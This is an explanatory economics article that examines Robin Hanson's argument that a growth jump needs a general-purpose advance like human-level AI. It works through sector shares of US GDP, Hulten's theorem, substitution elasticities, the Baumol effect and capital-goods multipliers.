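# General-purpose and sector-specific AI advances as sources of large jumps in economic growth

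## What is the argument that only a general advance could make growth jump?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services that an economy produces, and much of it comes from better technology. A sector-specific advance directly affects only one sector, such as farming, energy or manufacturing. For example, a better seed raises farm yields but doesn't change hospitals or law firms. A general-purpose advance applies to tasks in most sectors. A cheap machine that could do most of what people do at work would be one, because it would change farms, hospitals and law firms.

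A growth jump is a lasting rise of several-fold or more in the growth rate of total output. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the George Mason University economist Robin Hanson argued that no improvement to one small sector could produce such a jump, and that the most likely cause was a machine that could replace human labour.

### The measures the argument depends on

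Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. Statisticians can calculate it by adding up each industry's value added. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the US national accounts, defines value added in *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) as an industry's gross output minus its intermediate inputs. A bakery that sells 100 dollars of bread and buys 40 dollars of flour and power adds 60 dollars. Subtracting the inputs avoids counting the flour twice, once at the mill and again in the bread. A sector's share of GDP is its value added divided by GDP.

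GDP can also be divided by type of income. According to the notes to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* (2025), value added consists of employees' compensation, taxes on production and imports less subsidies, and gross operating surplus, which is roughly what remains for the owners of businesses and capital. The labour share, the part of national income paid for work, is usually put at 60 to 65 percent in the United States. It combines the wages of factory workers, which are also part of manufacturing's share of GDP, with the pay of nurses, drivers and accountants in other sectors. Hanson's argument depends on each sector he names being a small part of the total and labour being most of it.

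A further measure, total factor productivity (TFP), is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. Economists usually find its growth as a remainder:

growth of output = (capital share × growth of capital) + (labour share × growth of labour) + growth of TFP

Suppose capital grows by 3 percent a year and hours worked by 1 percent, with shares of one third and two thirds. Together they contribute about 1.7 points of growth. If output grows by 2.5 percent, the other 0.8 points are TFP growth, the part that more machines and hours do not account for and where most of the effect of better technology appears.

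An advance can also raise output once (a level effect) or make it grow faster from then on (a growth effect). Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and grows 2 percent a year, close to the 2.2 percent annual rate that the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP Price Index* (2026) gives for the United States in the second quarter of 2026.

| Case | At the start | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
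| Growth stays at 2 percent | 100 | 122 | 149 |
| One-off gain of 10 percent, then growth of 2 percent | 110 | 134 | 163 |
| Growth rises to 20 percent | 100 | 619 | 3,834 |

The one-off gain leaves the economy 10 percent richer than it would otherwise have been, in both year ten and year twenty. The gain would have to be about 400 percent to match the faster-growing economy after a decade, and the economy that received it would fall behind again the year after. In practice, the two effects are easy to confuse for a while. If the 10 percent gain arrived evenly over five years, measured growth would double to about 4 percent during those years, then drop back to 2 percent.

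Hanson had in mind a far bigger change than the one in the table. The world economy would double in between a week and a month, instead of about 15 years as it does now. A reader of the economist Arnold Kling's blog asked how people could start spending twice as much money within a month. Kling (2008) replied that the doubling refers to real output, so the economy would produce twice as much "real stuff" each month. He conceded that this requires productivity gains that are ridiculously fast by today's standards.

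### The steps of the argument

Set out as premises and conclusions, the case in IEEE Spectrum runs as follows.

1. Improving one part of a system in equal steps yields ever smaller gains to the whole. This holds for devices, for organisations and for entire industries.
2. In rich countries farming, mining, energy, communications, transport and construction each make up only a small percentage of economic activity.
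3. Manufacturing is small too, at less than 10 percent of US GDP, and even radical nanotechnology (the ability to build things with atomic precision) would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing.
4. Therefore no change that improves just one small sector could make growth jump.
5. Human time and attention are scarce everywhere in the economy. Wages take about two thirds of all income in the rich countries, and much of the remaining third pays for labour indirectly, since corporate income, for example, largely reflects the earlier efforts of entrepreneurs.
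6. Therefore the next jump is more likely to come from something that replaces or greatly improves human labour, and machine intelligence at the human level would qualify.

Hanson states the negative conclusion (step 4) flatly, and says only that a jump "seems more likely" to come from a general advance. The printed magazine article opens with his expectation of a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but on his blog Hanson called this a bit too bold. He gave the wording of his last draft, in which such a break "may" come and would be "just as dramatic" as the earlier ones.

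Hanson illustrates the first premise with the personal computer. Its power for a given price had doubled every couple of years, yet someone who used it for documents and spreadsheets noticed little difference from one generation to the next. The example is fair for a fixed set of uses, but cheaper computing also makes new uses possible. Hanson himself includes machine intelligence among these, since he expected computer hardware to become fast and cheap enough within a few decades to run a model of a human brain. So steady progress in one narrow line of products can be a step towards the general advance he describes. His premise is about improvements whose effects stay in one part of the economy, and the size of the industry where an invention originates doesn't tell us whether its effects will stay there.

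If nanotechnology reduced only the capital costs of manufacturing, the gain would be limited, because manufacturing is a small part of GDP and capital is only a part of manufacturing. If wages took two thirds of value added in factories, as Hanson says they do of income in general, the costs it could reduce would come to about 3 percent of GDP. This rough figure leaves out the effect on other sectors, which all buy machines made in factories, so cheaper manufacturing would also mean cheaper equipment for hospitals, farms and builders.

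The final conclusion does not follow from the fifth premise alone. Labour's large share of income shows that replacing labour would have a large effect, but that effect could be a one-off. Hanson saw this difficulty, noting that machines had replaced and aided people for centuries without setting off an explosion of growth. His answer relies on claims beyond the wage share, about how fast machine workers could be made and improved.

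### Three meanings of diminishing returns

Economists use the phrase "diminishing returns" for several different patterns, each of which has some bearing on technology and growth.

Hanson's first premise is that improving one part of a system brings diminishing returns. If a delivery takes ten hours, including one hour to load the truck, halving the loading time cuts the total to nine and a half hours. Halving it again saves another fifteen minutes, and a third halving saves seven and a half. Each step may be equally impressive engineering, but the other nine hours don't change, so the customer notices less and less.

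Capital has diminishing returns when a workforce of fixed size gets more machines of the same design. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because there are fewer workers per machine. In a standard textbook model where capital earns a third of income, going from 100 machines to 200 raises output by 26 percent. Adding the next 200 machines raises it by another 33 percent of its original level, or about 16 percent per hundred machines.

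Diminishing returns to research effort mean that each new idea takes more work than the last, because people found the easy ones first. Hanson mentions this exhaustion of "low-hanging fruit" elsewhere in the article to explain why growth may slow within an economic era. He weighs this against the fact that a larger economy can explore more innovations. He does not use it in his argument against small sectors.

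A reply to one of his arguments may not answer the others. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find neither supports nor undermines the claim that progress in a small sector cannot make the whole economy's growth jump. Machines that could also do the workers' jobs would ease the shortage of workers that makes extra capital less productive, but even a huge gain confined to loading trucks would still leave nine hours of driving.

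### How small the sectors are

The premises about sector size are easy to check for the United States. The first column below gives figures for the second quarter of 2024 from *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis updates its figures for all industries every quarter, and the second column gives a later share for five of the sectors. The mining share comes from the bureau's *Value Added by Industry* (2026), and the shares for transport, information, and education and health care come from companion series. The manufacturing share is an estimate by subtraction, not the bureau's own figure.

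| Sector | Share of GDP, mid-2024 (percent) | Later figure (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Farming, forestry, fishing and hunting | 0.8 | – |
| Mining, including oil and gas | 1.4 | 1.4 (early 2026) |
| Utilities | 1.5 | – |
| Transport and warehousing | 3.3 | 3.3 (third quarter of 2025) |
| Construction | 4.5 | – |
| Information, including telecommunications | 5.4 | 5.6 (end of 2025) |
| Manufacturing | 10.0 | about 9.4 (mid-2025, estimated) |
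| Education, health care and social assistance | 8.7 | 8.7 (mid-2026) |
| Government | 11.3 | – |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 12.1 | – |
| Professional and business services | 13.2 | – |
| Finance, insurance, real estate, rental and leasing | 21.2 | – |
| Arts, recreation, accommodation and food services | 4.5 | – |
| Other private services | 2.2 | – |

Hanson's six sectors do not exactly match the official categories. "Energy" is split between utilities and mining, and the closest match for "communications" is the information sector, which also includes publishing and software. Matched this way, the six sectors made up about 17 percent of GDP in mid-2024, or 27 percent with manufacturing. Even an advance that transformed all seven at once would have left nearly three quarters of the economy without direct improvement.

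Hanson's figure for manufacturing was too low when he wrote it. The goods-producing industries (farming, mining, construction and manufacturing) made up about 20 percent of GDP in 2008, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Mining accounted for 2.4 to 2.9 points of that, and farming for perhaps one point, judging from later years. Construction accounted for somewhere between 3.4 and 5 points, its range over the years covered by DBnomics' *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2022), which republishes the official data. That leaves roughly 11 to 13 percent of GDP for manufacturing. The Bureau has since revised its older estimates, so Hanson may have seen slightly different numbers.

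The share has since gradually fallen to the figure he gave. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis series, it was 11.7 percent in 2013 and 10.0 percent in mid-2024, with a brief dip to 9.9 percent in the spring of 2020. The table's estimate of 9.4 percent for 2025 comes from subtracting the other goods industries from the total for all goods industries, with farming and construction held at their 2024 shares. The error does little to weaken the argument, because a sector with 12 percent of GDP is still small enough for the argument to apply.

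Hanson's list leaves out some large service sectors. He names the sectors that people tend to associate with great inventions, which are now among the smaller ones. Private services, including utilities, transport and information, produced 73.1 percent of US GDP in early 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Finance and real estate alone make up a fifth of the economy, and professional and business services more than an eighth. Hanson's phrase "just one small sector" does not cover sectors of this size, and the article does not say how large a sector must be for his argument to stop applying.

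### What "general" can mean

An advance can be general across sectors but narrow in the tasks it performs. Farms, hospitals and steelworks all use accounting software, but only for their accounts. An advance can also be general across tasks. A machine that could do every job on a farm, from repairing the tractor to bargaining with the grain buyer, would be very general in this sense, even if a law confined it to farms and so made it sector-specific.

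Hanson pictures the work done by humans and machines as a landscape with a rising sea, where machines take over the low ground first. In his account, growth speeds up once the water covers a wide plateau, which represents many tasks that had all been slightly beyond the machines' reach. This requires machines to do "most important mental tasks" as well as people, but they don't have to be cleverer than people.

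An AI system could be general within research, the activity that produces new technology, while being narrow relative to the whole economy. Research requires ideas and calculations, but also laboratory equipment, experiments, materials and time for trials to run. Software that only proves theorems would supply one of these inputs. An automated laboratory that could choose its questions and carry out the experiments would supply most of them, without doing unrelated work such as cooking or selling houses.

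### Where the argument can fail

A sector's share of GDP may understate how much the rest of the economy depends on it. Value added measures what an industry earns, and an industry whose product is cheap and plentiful earns little even if others rely on it heavily. Utilities account for 1.5 percent of US GDP, but few of the other sectors in the table could work for a day without electricity. A sector's share is a reasonable guide to the benefit of a small improvement in that sector. Whether it is still a reasonable guide for a very large improvement depends on how the rest of the economy can respond and whether new uses appear.

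Research may be an exception to the rule about small sectors. It employs few people, but every industry can use its results, and faster research could in principle raise the rate at which everything else improves. Hanson's partial reply is that most small innovative gains come from builders and users in the course of their work, and few from research labs. If that is right, automating the labs would speed up only a minor source of progress. He offers no figures for this claim, although his reply depends on it.

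AI may also fall short of the generality the argument requires. Hanson thought the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century lay in copying a particular person's brain, and a faithful copy would have that person's breadth of ability from the start. Kling doubted that such a copy was possible because a brain depends on the physical experience of its body. He argued that an emulation that had never lived in his body could not make it catch a baseball. His readers replied that a copy would keep the learned skill or could acquire it with practice. Current AI systems learn from data instead of copying a person's brain, so they are not guaranteed to have that breadth. They can be excellent at some parts of a job and unreliable at others, and how much human work they can do has to be measured.

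## How much could unlimited progress in one sector add to output?

Hanson's first premise is that equal improvements to one part of a system bring ever smaller gains to the whole, but he doesn't quantify those gains. Economists can use a theorem to calculate them for small improvements. For very large improvements, they must also make an assumption about how easily the rest of the economy can replace one thing with another.

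### Small improvements

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a simple rule for the effect of one industry's progress on the whole economy:

growth of total TFP = sum over all sectors of (sector's sales ÷ GDP) × (growth of sector's productivity)

The ratio of a sector's sales to GDP is its Domar weight, named after the economist Evsey Domar. Suppose GDP is 1,000 dollars and bakers sell 100 dollars of bread, so baking has a Domar weight of 10 percent. If the bakers learn to get 1 percent more bread from the same flour, ovens and hours of work, the country gains a dollar of bread, or 0.1 percent of GDP.

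Domar weights use sales, while the sector shares above use value added. Both give the same answer if the measure of productivity matches the weight. If these bakers' value added is 60 dollars, as in the earlier example, their share of GDP is 6 percent. The extra dollar of bread is 1 percent of their sales but 1.67 percent of their value added, and 6 percent of 1.67 percent is again 0.1 percent. Domar weights add up to more than 100 percent because sales, unlike value added, count the flour twice. If every sector got 1 percent more from its inputs, GDP would therefore rise by more than 1 percent. The calculations below use value-added shares, so a sector's productivity means what it gets from its own workers and machines.

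The theorem holds for an efficient economy, where competition has already put workers and machines where they add the most value. Moving a few of them elsewhere gains almost nothing, so the direct saving is the whole effect. To estimate it, economists need to know the industry's sales, but not who its customers are or what they could use instead.

Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, stress that Hulten's result is only a first-order approximation around the economy's present position, so it becomes unreliable when the improvement is large. A sector's weight changes as its productivity rises. If the weight stayed at 10 percent, each doubling of productivity would raise output by about 7 percent, and a thousandfold improvement (roughly ten doublings) would double output. But if bread became a thousand times cheaper, it would take up a tiny part of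 anyone's budget, and a further doubling of bakers' productivity would save hardly anything.

### The elasticity of substitution

The change in the weight depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). This is the percentage change in the relative quantities of two things people use when their relative price changes by one percent. If bread becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to everything else and σ is 0.5, people buy about 5 percent more of it relative to everything else. They spend less on bread because the quantity rises by less than the price falls. They would spend the same amount if σ were one, and more if σ were above one.

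A standard production function keeps σ constant at every price. For two groups of tasks, with outputs Y₁ and Y₂, total output is

Y = [a₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where a₁ and a₂ are fixed numbers that reflect the importance of each group. The formula is easier to follow at σ = 0.5. If both a's are one, it reduces to 1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂. When both groups produce 100, total output is 50. Raise the first to 200 and the total rises to 67, raise it to 1,000 and the total is 91. However large the first group's output becomes, the total never exceeds 100, the output of the second group.

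The second group is then a weak link, meaning that production requires it and that it limits total output when it improves slowly. Any task can be a weak link when σ is below one.

### A ceiling on the gain

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this function to ask how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive. If these tasks now account for a share s of all costs, the answer follows in three steps.

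1. In a competitive economy the cost share of each group follows from the production function. For the group that does not improve it is 1 − s = a₂ × (Y₂/Y)^((σ−1)/σ).
2. Let Y₁ grow without limit. With σ below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the first term in the production function shrinks to zero. What remains is a new output of a₂^(σ/(σ−1)) × Y₂.
3. Divide this by the old output Y and substitute the cost share from the first step. The ratio of new to old output is

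(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For small shares, the proportional gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5 this equals s, so a group of tasks with 2 percent of costs could add about 2 percent to output. The table gives the ratio of new to old output for four shares. Jones and Tonetti work out the cases of software and of half of labour income, which stands for all cognitive tasks that a remote worker with a computer could do. The other two cases apply the same formula to manufacturing's 10 percent of GDP and to all labour income.

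| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Manufacturing (10 percent) | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.37 |
| Half of labour income (one third) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| All labour income (two thirds) | 1.60 | 3.00 | 27.0 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3 and report that unlimited progress in work accounting for half of labour income would multiply output by about 1.18, although the exact value rounds to 1.19. Jones (2026) said in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk at Stanford, that with infinite software "we'd be just 2% richer". That figure assumes σ = 0.5; at σ = 0.3, the gain would be under 1 percent.

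The gain rises faster than the share. At σ = 0.5, doubling the share from one third to two thirds raises the gain from 50 percent to 200 percent, because each task that becomes free also removes a limit on the value of the others. These figures illustrate Hanson's contrast between small sectors and labour. Both gains are one-off, since every entry in the table is a level effect.

In January 2026, when their preferred σ was 0.5, Jones and Tonetti noted in their slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) that automating cognitive work completely within a decade could raise growth by about 5 percentage points a year during that decade. (With compounding, the 50 percent gain comes to about 4 points.)

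### What happens to the freed workers and machines?

The formula assumes "no other changes", in Jones and Tonetti's words, including to the output of the remaining tasks, Y₂. But infinite productivity in some tasks frees practically all the workers and machines that used to do them, and the formula leaves these workers and machines idle.

The gain can depend on whether freed workers move to other tasks. Consider a delivery firm with one loader and nine drivers, where every parcel needs both loading and driving, so σ is zero. If loading becomes instantaneous and the loader goes home, the nine drivers deliver as many parcels as before. Deliveries rise by 11 percent if the loader drives a tenth truck instead.

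The same correction works for any σ. The remaining tasks used a share 1 − s of all workers and machines, and now they can have all of them. If the newcomers are as productive there as the people and machines already in place, Y₂ grows by a factor of 1/(1−s). Multiplying the earlier formula by this factor adds one to its exponent, and since σ/(1−σ) + 1 = 1/(1−σ), the ratio of new to old output becomes

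(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

Baqaee and Farhi's model gives the same two limits when one producer's productivity grows without bound. It yields the first formula if labour cannot move between producers and the second if labour moves freely.

| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent) | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Manufacturing (10 percent) | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
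| Half of labour income (one third) | 1.78 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| All labour income (two thirds) | 4.80 | 9.00 | 81.0 |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ, automating cognitive work completely would raise output by 19 percent if the former office workers stayed idle and by 78 percent if they all moved to other work. The true figure probably lies between the two and rises with time. Programmers and accountants can retrain as electricians and nurses, but it takes years, and many would be worse at those jobs than the people who chose them.

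The last row of the second table is much harder to believe. If machines did everything that people are now paid for, the remaining third of costs would be payments for buildings, equipment and land, which freed workers can't replace. The first table is the better guide to that case, as long as the stock of buildings and equipment stays the same.

Both tables hold the capital stock fixed. A richer economy would save and invest more, and the extra capital would raise output further. In the textbook model where capital earns a third of income, the 23 percent gain for manufacturing at σ = 0.5 would reach about 37 percent once capital had grown in line with output, but this would still raise only the level of output and not its long-run growth rate.

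Even under the more generous formula, unlimited progress in a sector of the size Hanson had in mind would add too little to output to count as a growth jump. Unlimited progress in all of manufacturing would raise output by 23 percent, which an economy growing at 2 percent a year gains in about eleven years anyway. Unlimited progress in software would add as much as one or two years of ordinary growth.

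### The Baumol effect

In a more realistic case than unlimited overnight progress, a sector improves quickly for decades while its share of spending shrinks. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who used it in 1967 to help explain why slow-improving services take up a growing share of spending.

Suppose a sector makes up 10 percent of GDP and its productivity grows 20 percent a year faster than the rest of the economy's, with σ = 0.5 and workers free to move. (The 20 percent rate compounds continuously, so it amounts to 22 percent from one year to the next.) Each year, the price of the sector's product falls by 20 percent relative to other prices, and customers raise the relative quantity they buy by half as much, 10 percent. Because productivity rises faster than the quantity sold, the sector needs fewer workers, and some move to other sectors. Spending on its product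 falls by 10 percent a year relative to spending on everything else.

By Hulten's theorem, the sector's contribution to growth in any year is its current share times 20 percent. The theorem applies here because it only needs to hold for one small step at a time, with the share updated at each step.

| Year | Sector's share of GDP (percent) | Contribution to yearly growth (percentage points) | Total gain in output so far (percent) |
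|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 19.8 |
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 22.1 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 23.5 |

At first, this sector doubles the economy's growth rate from 2 to 4 percent. After twenty years, its productivity is 55 times higher relative to the rest of the economy and still improving as fast as before, but the boost to growth has almost gone. The total gain approaches a ceiling of 23.5 percent, which the second table rounds to a factor of 1.23.

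Faster progress in one sector only makes its contribution to growth fade sooner. To raise the economy's annual growth from 2 to 20 percent, a sector that makes up a tenth of GDP would have to contribute 18 percentage points, which means multiplying its productivity by about six in a year. If it kept up that pace, its contribution would fall to about 8 points after one year and 3 after two, so the economy would grow very fast for a year or two but would not sustain that rate.

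The effect also appears in historical data, but it is much milder there. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that the shift of sales towards sectors with slow productivity growth took 20 percentage points off the total growth of American TFP between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year. This is a noticeable loss compared with the growth of TFP in the private business sector, which according to Jones and Tonetti has been 1.2 percent a year since 1950.

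### What is the elasticity?

These results depend heavily on σ. When the affected work accounts for half of labour income, increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.75 raises the gain in output from 19 percent to 238 percent, even if the freed workers stay idle. Jones and Tonetti changed their preferred value from 0.5 to 0.3 between January and March 2026, which cut their result for cognitive work by more than half.

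They base the lower value mainly on research into a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. This measures how much firms increase the number of machines per worker when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. These averaged 0.9, close to the value of one that many economic models assume for convenience.

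Gechert and colleagues argue that this average is much too high. Researchers can set up an estimate in many ways, and they are more likely to publish a positive and statistically significant result. An imprecise estimate is significant only if it is large. Without this selection, precise and imprecise studies should give similar results on average. Correcting for it lowered the mean to 0.5. Giving more weight to studies with the methods they consider best lowered it to 0.3, with an upper limit of 0.6 on the 95 percent confidence interval. Most of the drop from 0.5 to 0.3 comes from two choices, preferring comparisons of industries to comparisons of countries and using information on how firms choose their capital as well as their labour. A reader who accepts the correction for publication bias but not these two choices should use a value nearer 0.5.

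Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, used records of American factories to compare places with high and low wages. They found an elasticity of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a single plant and 0.5 to 0.7 for manufacturing as a whole. The figure for manufacturing is larger because higher wages also shift business from plants that use many workers to plants that use many machines. If firms can change their technology too, the elasticity rises further, to somewhere between the original estimate and one. Jones and Tonetti also cite an estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 from Young (2025), *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*.

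The formula uses the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, which none of these figures measures. Jones and Tonetti treat the figures as an upper limit on σ. When wages rise, firms change how much of each task they produce and shift some tasks from people to machines. Estimates of substitution between capital and labour capture both responses, while σ captures only the first and should therefore be smaller. This is why the value of 0.3 is at or below the estimates. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of income paid to computers has fallen while computing power has grown enormously, as an elasticity below one implies.

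The upper limit is useful only if it is below one, and some estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are higher. Oberfield and Raval list two well-known examples, 1.25 from Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman and 1.3 to 1.6 from Thomas Piketty. The first relies on differences between countries, and Gechert and colleagues found that this method raises estimates. Jerbashian's *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* is more relevant to AI. It separates types of capital in a panel of European countries and finds that information technology and intellectual property, taken together, were substitutes for labour, with an elasticity above one, while traditional capital was a complement.

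This result is consistent with a low σ between tasks. A bookkeeping program can easily replace bookkeepers, but the firm still needs a delivery driver. However, for the kind of capital closest to AI, estimates for capital and labour are no longer evidence that σ is low.

Research on trade between industries gives more direct support when the "tasks" are whole sectors. Baqaee and Farhi cite several studies that found elasticities of substitution well below one, and sometimes close to zero, between the inputs firms buy. Those studies cover disruptions lasting months or a few years, when a carmaker without steel may have to stop production, whereas over decades it could redesign the car. Research on the long shift from farming to factories to services also finds elasticities different from one, which Baqaee and Farhi read as evidence that sectors are complements in the long run too.

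A value of σ below one is well supported for broad sectors, since I-beams, haircuts and hospital care are clearly poor substitutes for each other. The exact value is much less certain, and anything from 0.3 to 0.75 seems defensible. All the estimates come from price changes of ordinary size, but the formula assumes that σ stays constant as a price falls to zero, which no data can confirm. People may find new uses for goods that become very cheap.

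### Why the ceiling disappears at one

As σ approaches one, the exponents in both formulas grow without limit, and so does the ceiling. For a sector with 10 percent of GDP and workers free to move, unlimited productivity would multiply output by 1.2 at σ = 0.5, by 2.9 at σ = 0.9 and by more than 37,000 at σ = 0.99. At exactly one, the production function takes the form known as Cobb-Douglas:

Y = Y₁^s × Y₂^(1−s)

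Each doubling of the first sector's output now raises total output by the same percentage. When the product becomes cheaper, customers buy proportionally more of it, so the sector keeps its 10 percent of spending. There is no Baumol effect, and Hulten's rule with a constant weight holds for improvements of any size. The sector that improves 20 percent a year adds 2 percentage points to growth every year.

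That would be a true growth effect, but a modest one, because the sector's small share limits how fast output grows even where the eventual gain has no limit. Unless σ is above one, a sector's contribution to growth in any year is at most its starting share times its rate of improvement. Lifting growth from 2 to 20 percent would take a sixfold improvement in the sector's productivity every year, and at σ = 1 that pace would have to continue for as long as the fast growth did.

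A small sector's steady progress could transform the economy by itself only if σ were above one. At σ = 1.5, the sector in the example would grow from 10 percent of GDP to 23 percent after ten years and 69 percent after thirty, and its yearly contribution to growth would rise from 2 points to nearly 14. Customers would be using its product in place of most other things they buy. Bread and steel can't replace most other purchases, and a product that could would be general in Hanson's sense, whichever industry it came from.

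## When does a sector matter more than its share of GDP?

The ceilings in the tables above follow from a sector's share of costs, so they would be too low if some sectors mattered more than their share suggests. Electricity is an obvious candidate, since so much else depends on it.

### Inputs that nothing can replace

Walmart and the American electricity industry each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP. By Hulten's theorem, the same small setback to either would reduce GDP by the same amount, but Baqaee and Farhi argue that a large setback would do far more damage in electricity. If Walmart closed, its customers could shop elsewhere, but a steelworks without power has to stop. As an essential input becomes scarcer, its price rises proportionally more than its quantity falls, so buyers spend a growing share of their income on it and each further loss reduces GDP by more than the one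 before.

Abundance has the opposite effect. The table applies the production function from the previous section to an input that accounts for 4 percent of costs, holding all other inputs fixed. At σ = 1, the input's share stays at 4 percent regardless of its quantity.

| Supply of the input | Change in total output, σ = 1 (percent) | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 90 percent | −8.8 | −26.5 | −62.0 |
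| Falls by half | −2.7 | −3.8 | −6.2 |
| Doubles | +2.8 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| Rises tenfold | +9.6 | +3.7 | +1.8 |
| Rises without limit | no ceiling | +4.2 | +1.8 |

The harder an input is to replace, the more output falls when it becomes scarce and the less output rises when it becomes abundant. Baqaee and Farhi find this pattern in a model of the US economy that uses data for 88 industries. Oil and gas has roughly the same sales as retail trade, but a large fall in its productivity reduces output much more, and a rise adds less than an equal rise in retail. Almost every industry uses oil, and oil producers buy few inputs from other industries, so they can't make up for a shortage by buying more of those inputs. The simulation assumes that workers can't change industries, which is more realistic for a single year than for a decade.

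In the oil crises of the 1970s, oil mattered more than its initial share of GDP suggested. A barrel of crude rose from $3.50 in 1972 to $11 in 1974 and a peak of $37 in 1980, after production cuts by the exporters' cartel OPEC, the Iranian revolution and Iraq's invasion of Iran. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that world oil production fell 13 percent below its trend. The world spent 1.8 percent of its GDP on crude oil in 1972, and multiplying that share by the 13 percent fall gives a loss of 0.23 percent of world output. But by 1979 oil's share had risen to 7.6 percent. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7 percent, raises the estimated loss to 0.61 percent, almost three times as much.

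The size of the supply cut is uncertain but doesn't affect the ratio between the two estimates, which does depend on attributing the whole rise in oil spending to the shortage. The calculation also leaves out lost investment and employment, so the true cost was probably higher.

These results favour Hanson on gains. A sector's share rises when its product is scarce, so the share already reflects how much a little more would help. One percent more oil was worth about four times as much in 1979 as in 1972, relative to world GDP. Electricity is plentiful today, so more of it would add little, but other sectors need ample power to grow fast. If the rest of the economy grew by 20 percent a year and power stations didn't keep up, electricity would soon limit growth. Building more power stations would remove that limit, but the growth itself would have to come from the other sectors.

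The Baumol effect also supports Hanson's view. American TFP grew 68 percent between 1948 and 2014, but Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it would have grown 87 percent if every industry had kept its 1948 weight. Not all of this difference is evidence of a low σ, because people may also spend more on slow-improving services as they get richer, and the calculation doesn't separate the two causes.

### Sectors that supply capital goods

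Construction firms and machine makers supply the buildings and equipment that other sectors use. When machines become cheaper, firms in every industry have more equipment per worker, and some of that equipment helps make the next machines.

To see how much this can add, suppose machine makers produce 20 percent of GDP, everyone else produces consumer goods, and capital earns a third of income in both groups. Suppose also that productivity in machine making starts to grow 1 percentage point a year faster, while each group's share of spending stays the same.

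1. The output of machines grows faster by 1 point directly. It also gains a third of the extra growth in the stock of machines that the machine makers themselves use. In the long run stock and output grow at the same rate, so the extra growth x satisfies x = 1 + x/3, which gives 1.5 points.
2. Consumer-goods firms have not become more productive, but they use the extra machines. Their output grows faster by a third of 1.5 points, or 0.5 points.
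3. GDP growth rises by 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7 points.

The sector's share alone would give 0.2 points, so the effect of the improvement in machine making is three and a half times what its share implies. The same improvement in consumer goods would have exactly the effect implied by its share.

*Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) calculates such multipliers for the 16 sectors of the private US economy, using data from 1950 to 2018. The calculation accounts for which sectors supply materials to the others and which supply investment goods. Some sectors have more than three times the influence on long-run GDP growth that their share of value added would suggest. The multiple is about three for construction, durable goods (which include machinery and vehicles), and professional and business services.

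Construction produced only 5 percent of private value added on average, but Foerster and colleagues estimate that it took roughly 1 percentage point off trend GDP growth between 1950 and 1980. Its trend productivity growth was around 5 percent a year in the 1950s and then declined for about two decades. Based on its share alone, a 5-point decline would have lowered GDP growth by only a quarter of a point. Durable goods raised growth in the 1990s, then lowered it by almost 2 points between 2000 and 2018. Overall, trend GDP growth fell by nearly 3 points after 1950, and Foerster and colleagues attribute about three quarters of its long-run changes to causes specific to individual sectors.

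These estimates are quite uncertain. Sixty-nine years of data contain only eight independent observations of such slow trends for each series. An earlier summary, *How Have Changing Sectoral Trends Affected GDP Growth?* (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2019), put the slowdown at 2.3 points and named nondurable goods, not durable goods, among the three leading sectors. Part of construction's poor record may come from errors in measuring its output. The method can also misclassify a general-purpose technology as a set of sector-specific changes if the technology takes a decade or more to spread between industries, as semiconductors did. The three-quarters figure is therefore weak evidence of how much general-purpose technologies have contributed.

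Still, the multipliers make a growth jump from a single sector easier to imagine. Durable goods produced 13 percent of private value added on average. With a multiplier of three, each extra percentage point of productivity growth there would add about 0.4 points to GDP growth. Productivity in durable goods grew 2.1 percent a year on average, while Jones and Tonetti report TFP growth of 12.8 percent a year in the computer industry from 1987 to 2017. If all durable goods improved that fast, GDP growth would rise by about 4 points, from 2 to 6 percent. This tripling would count as a growth jump if it lasted.

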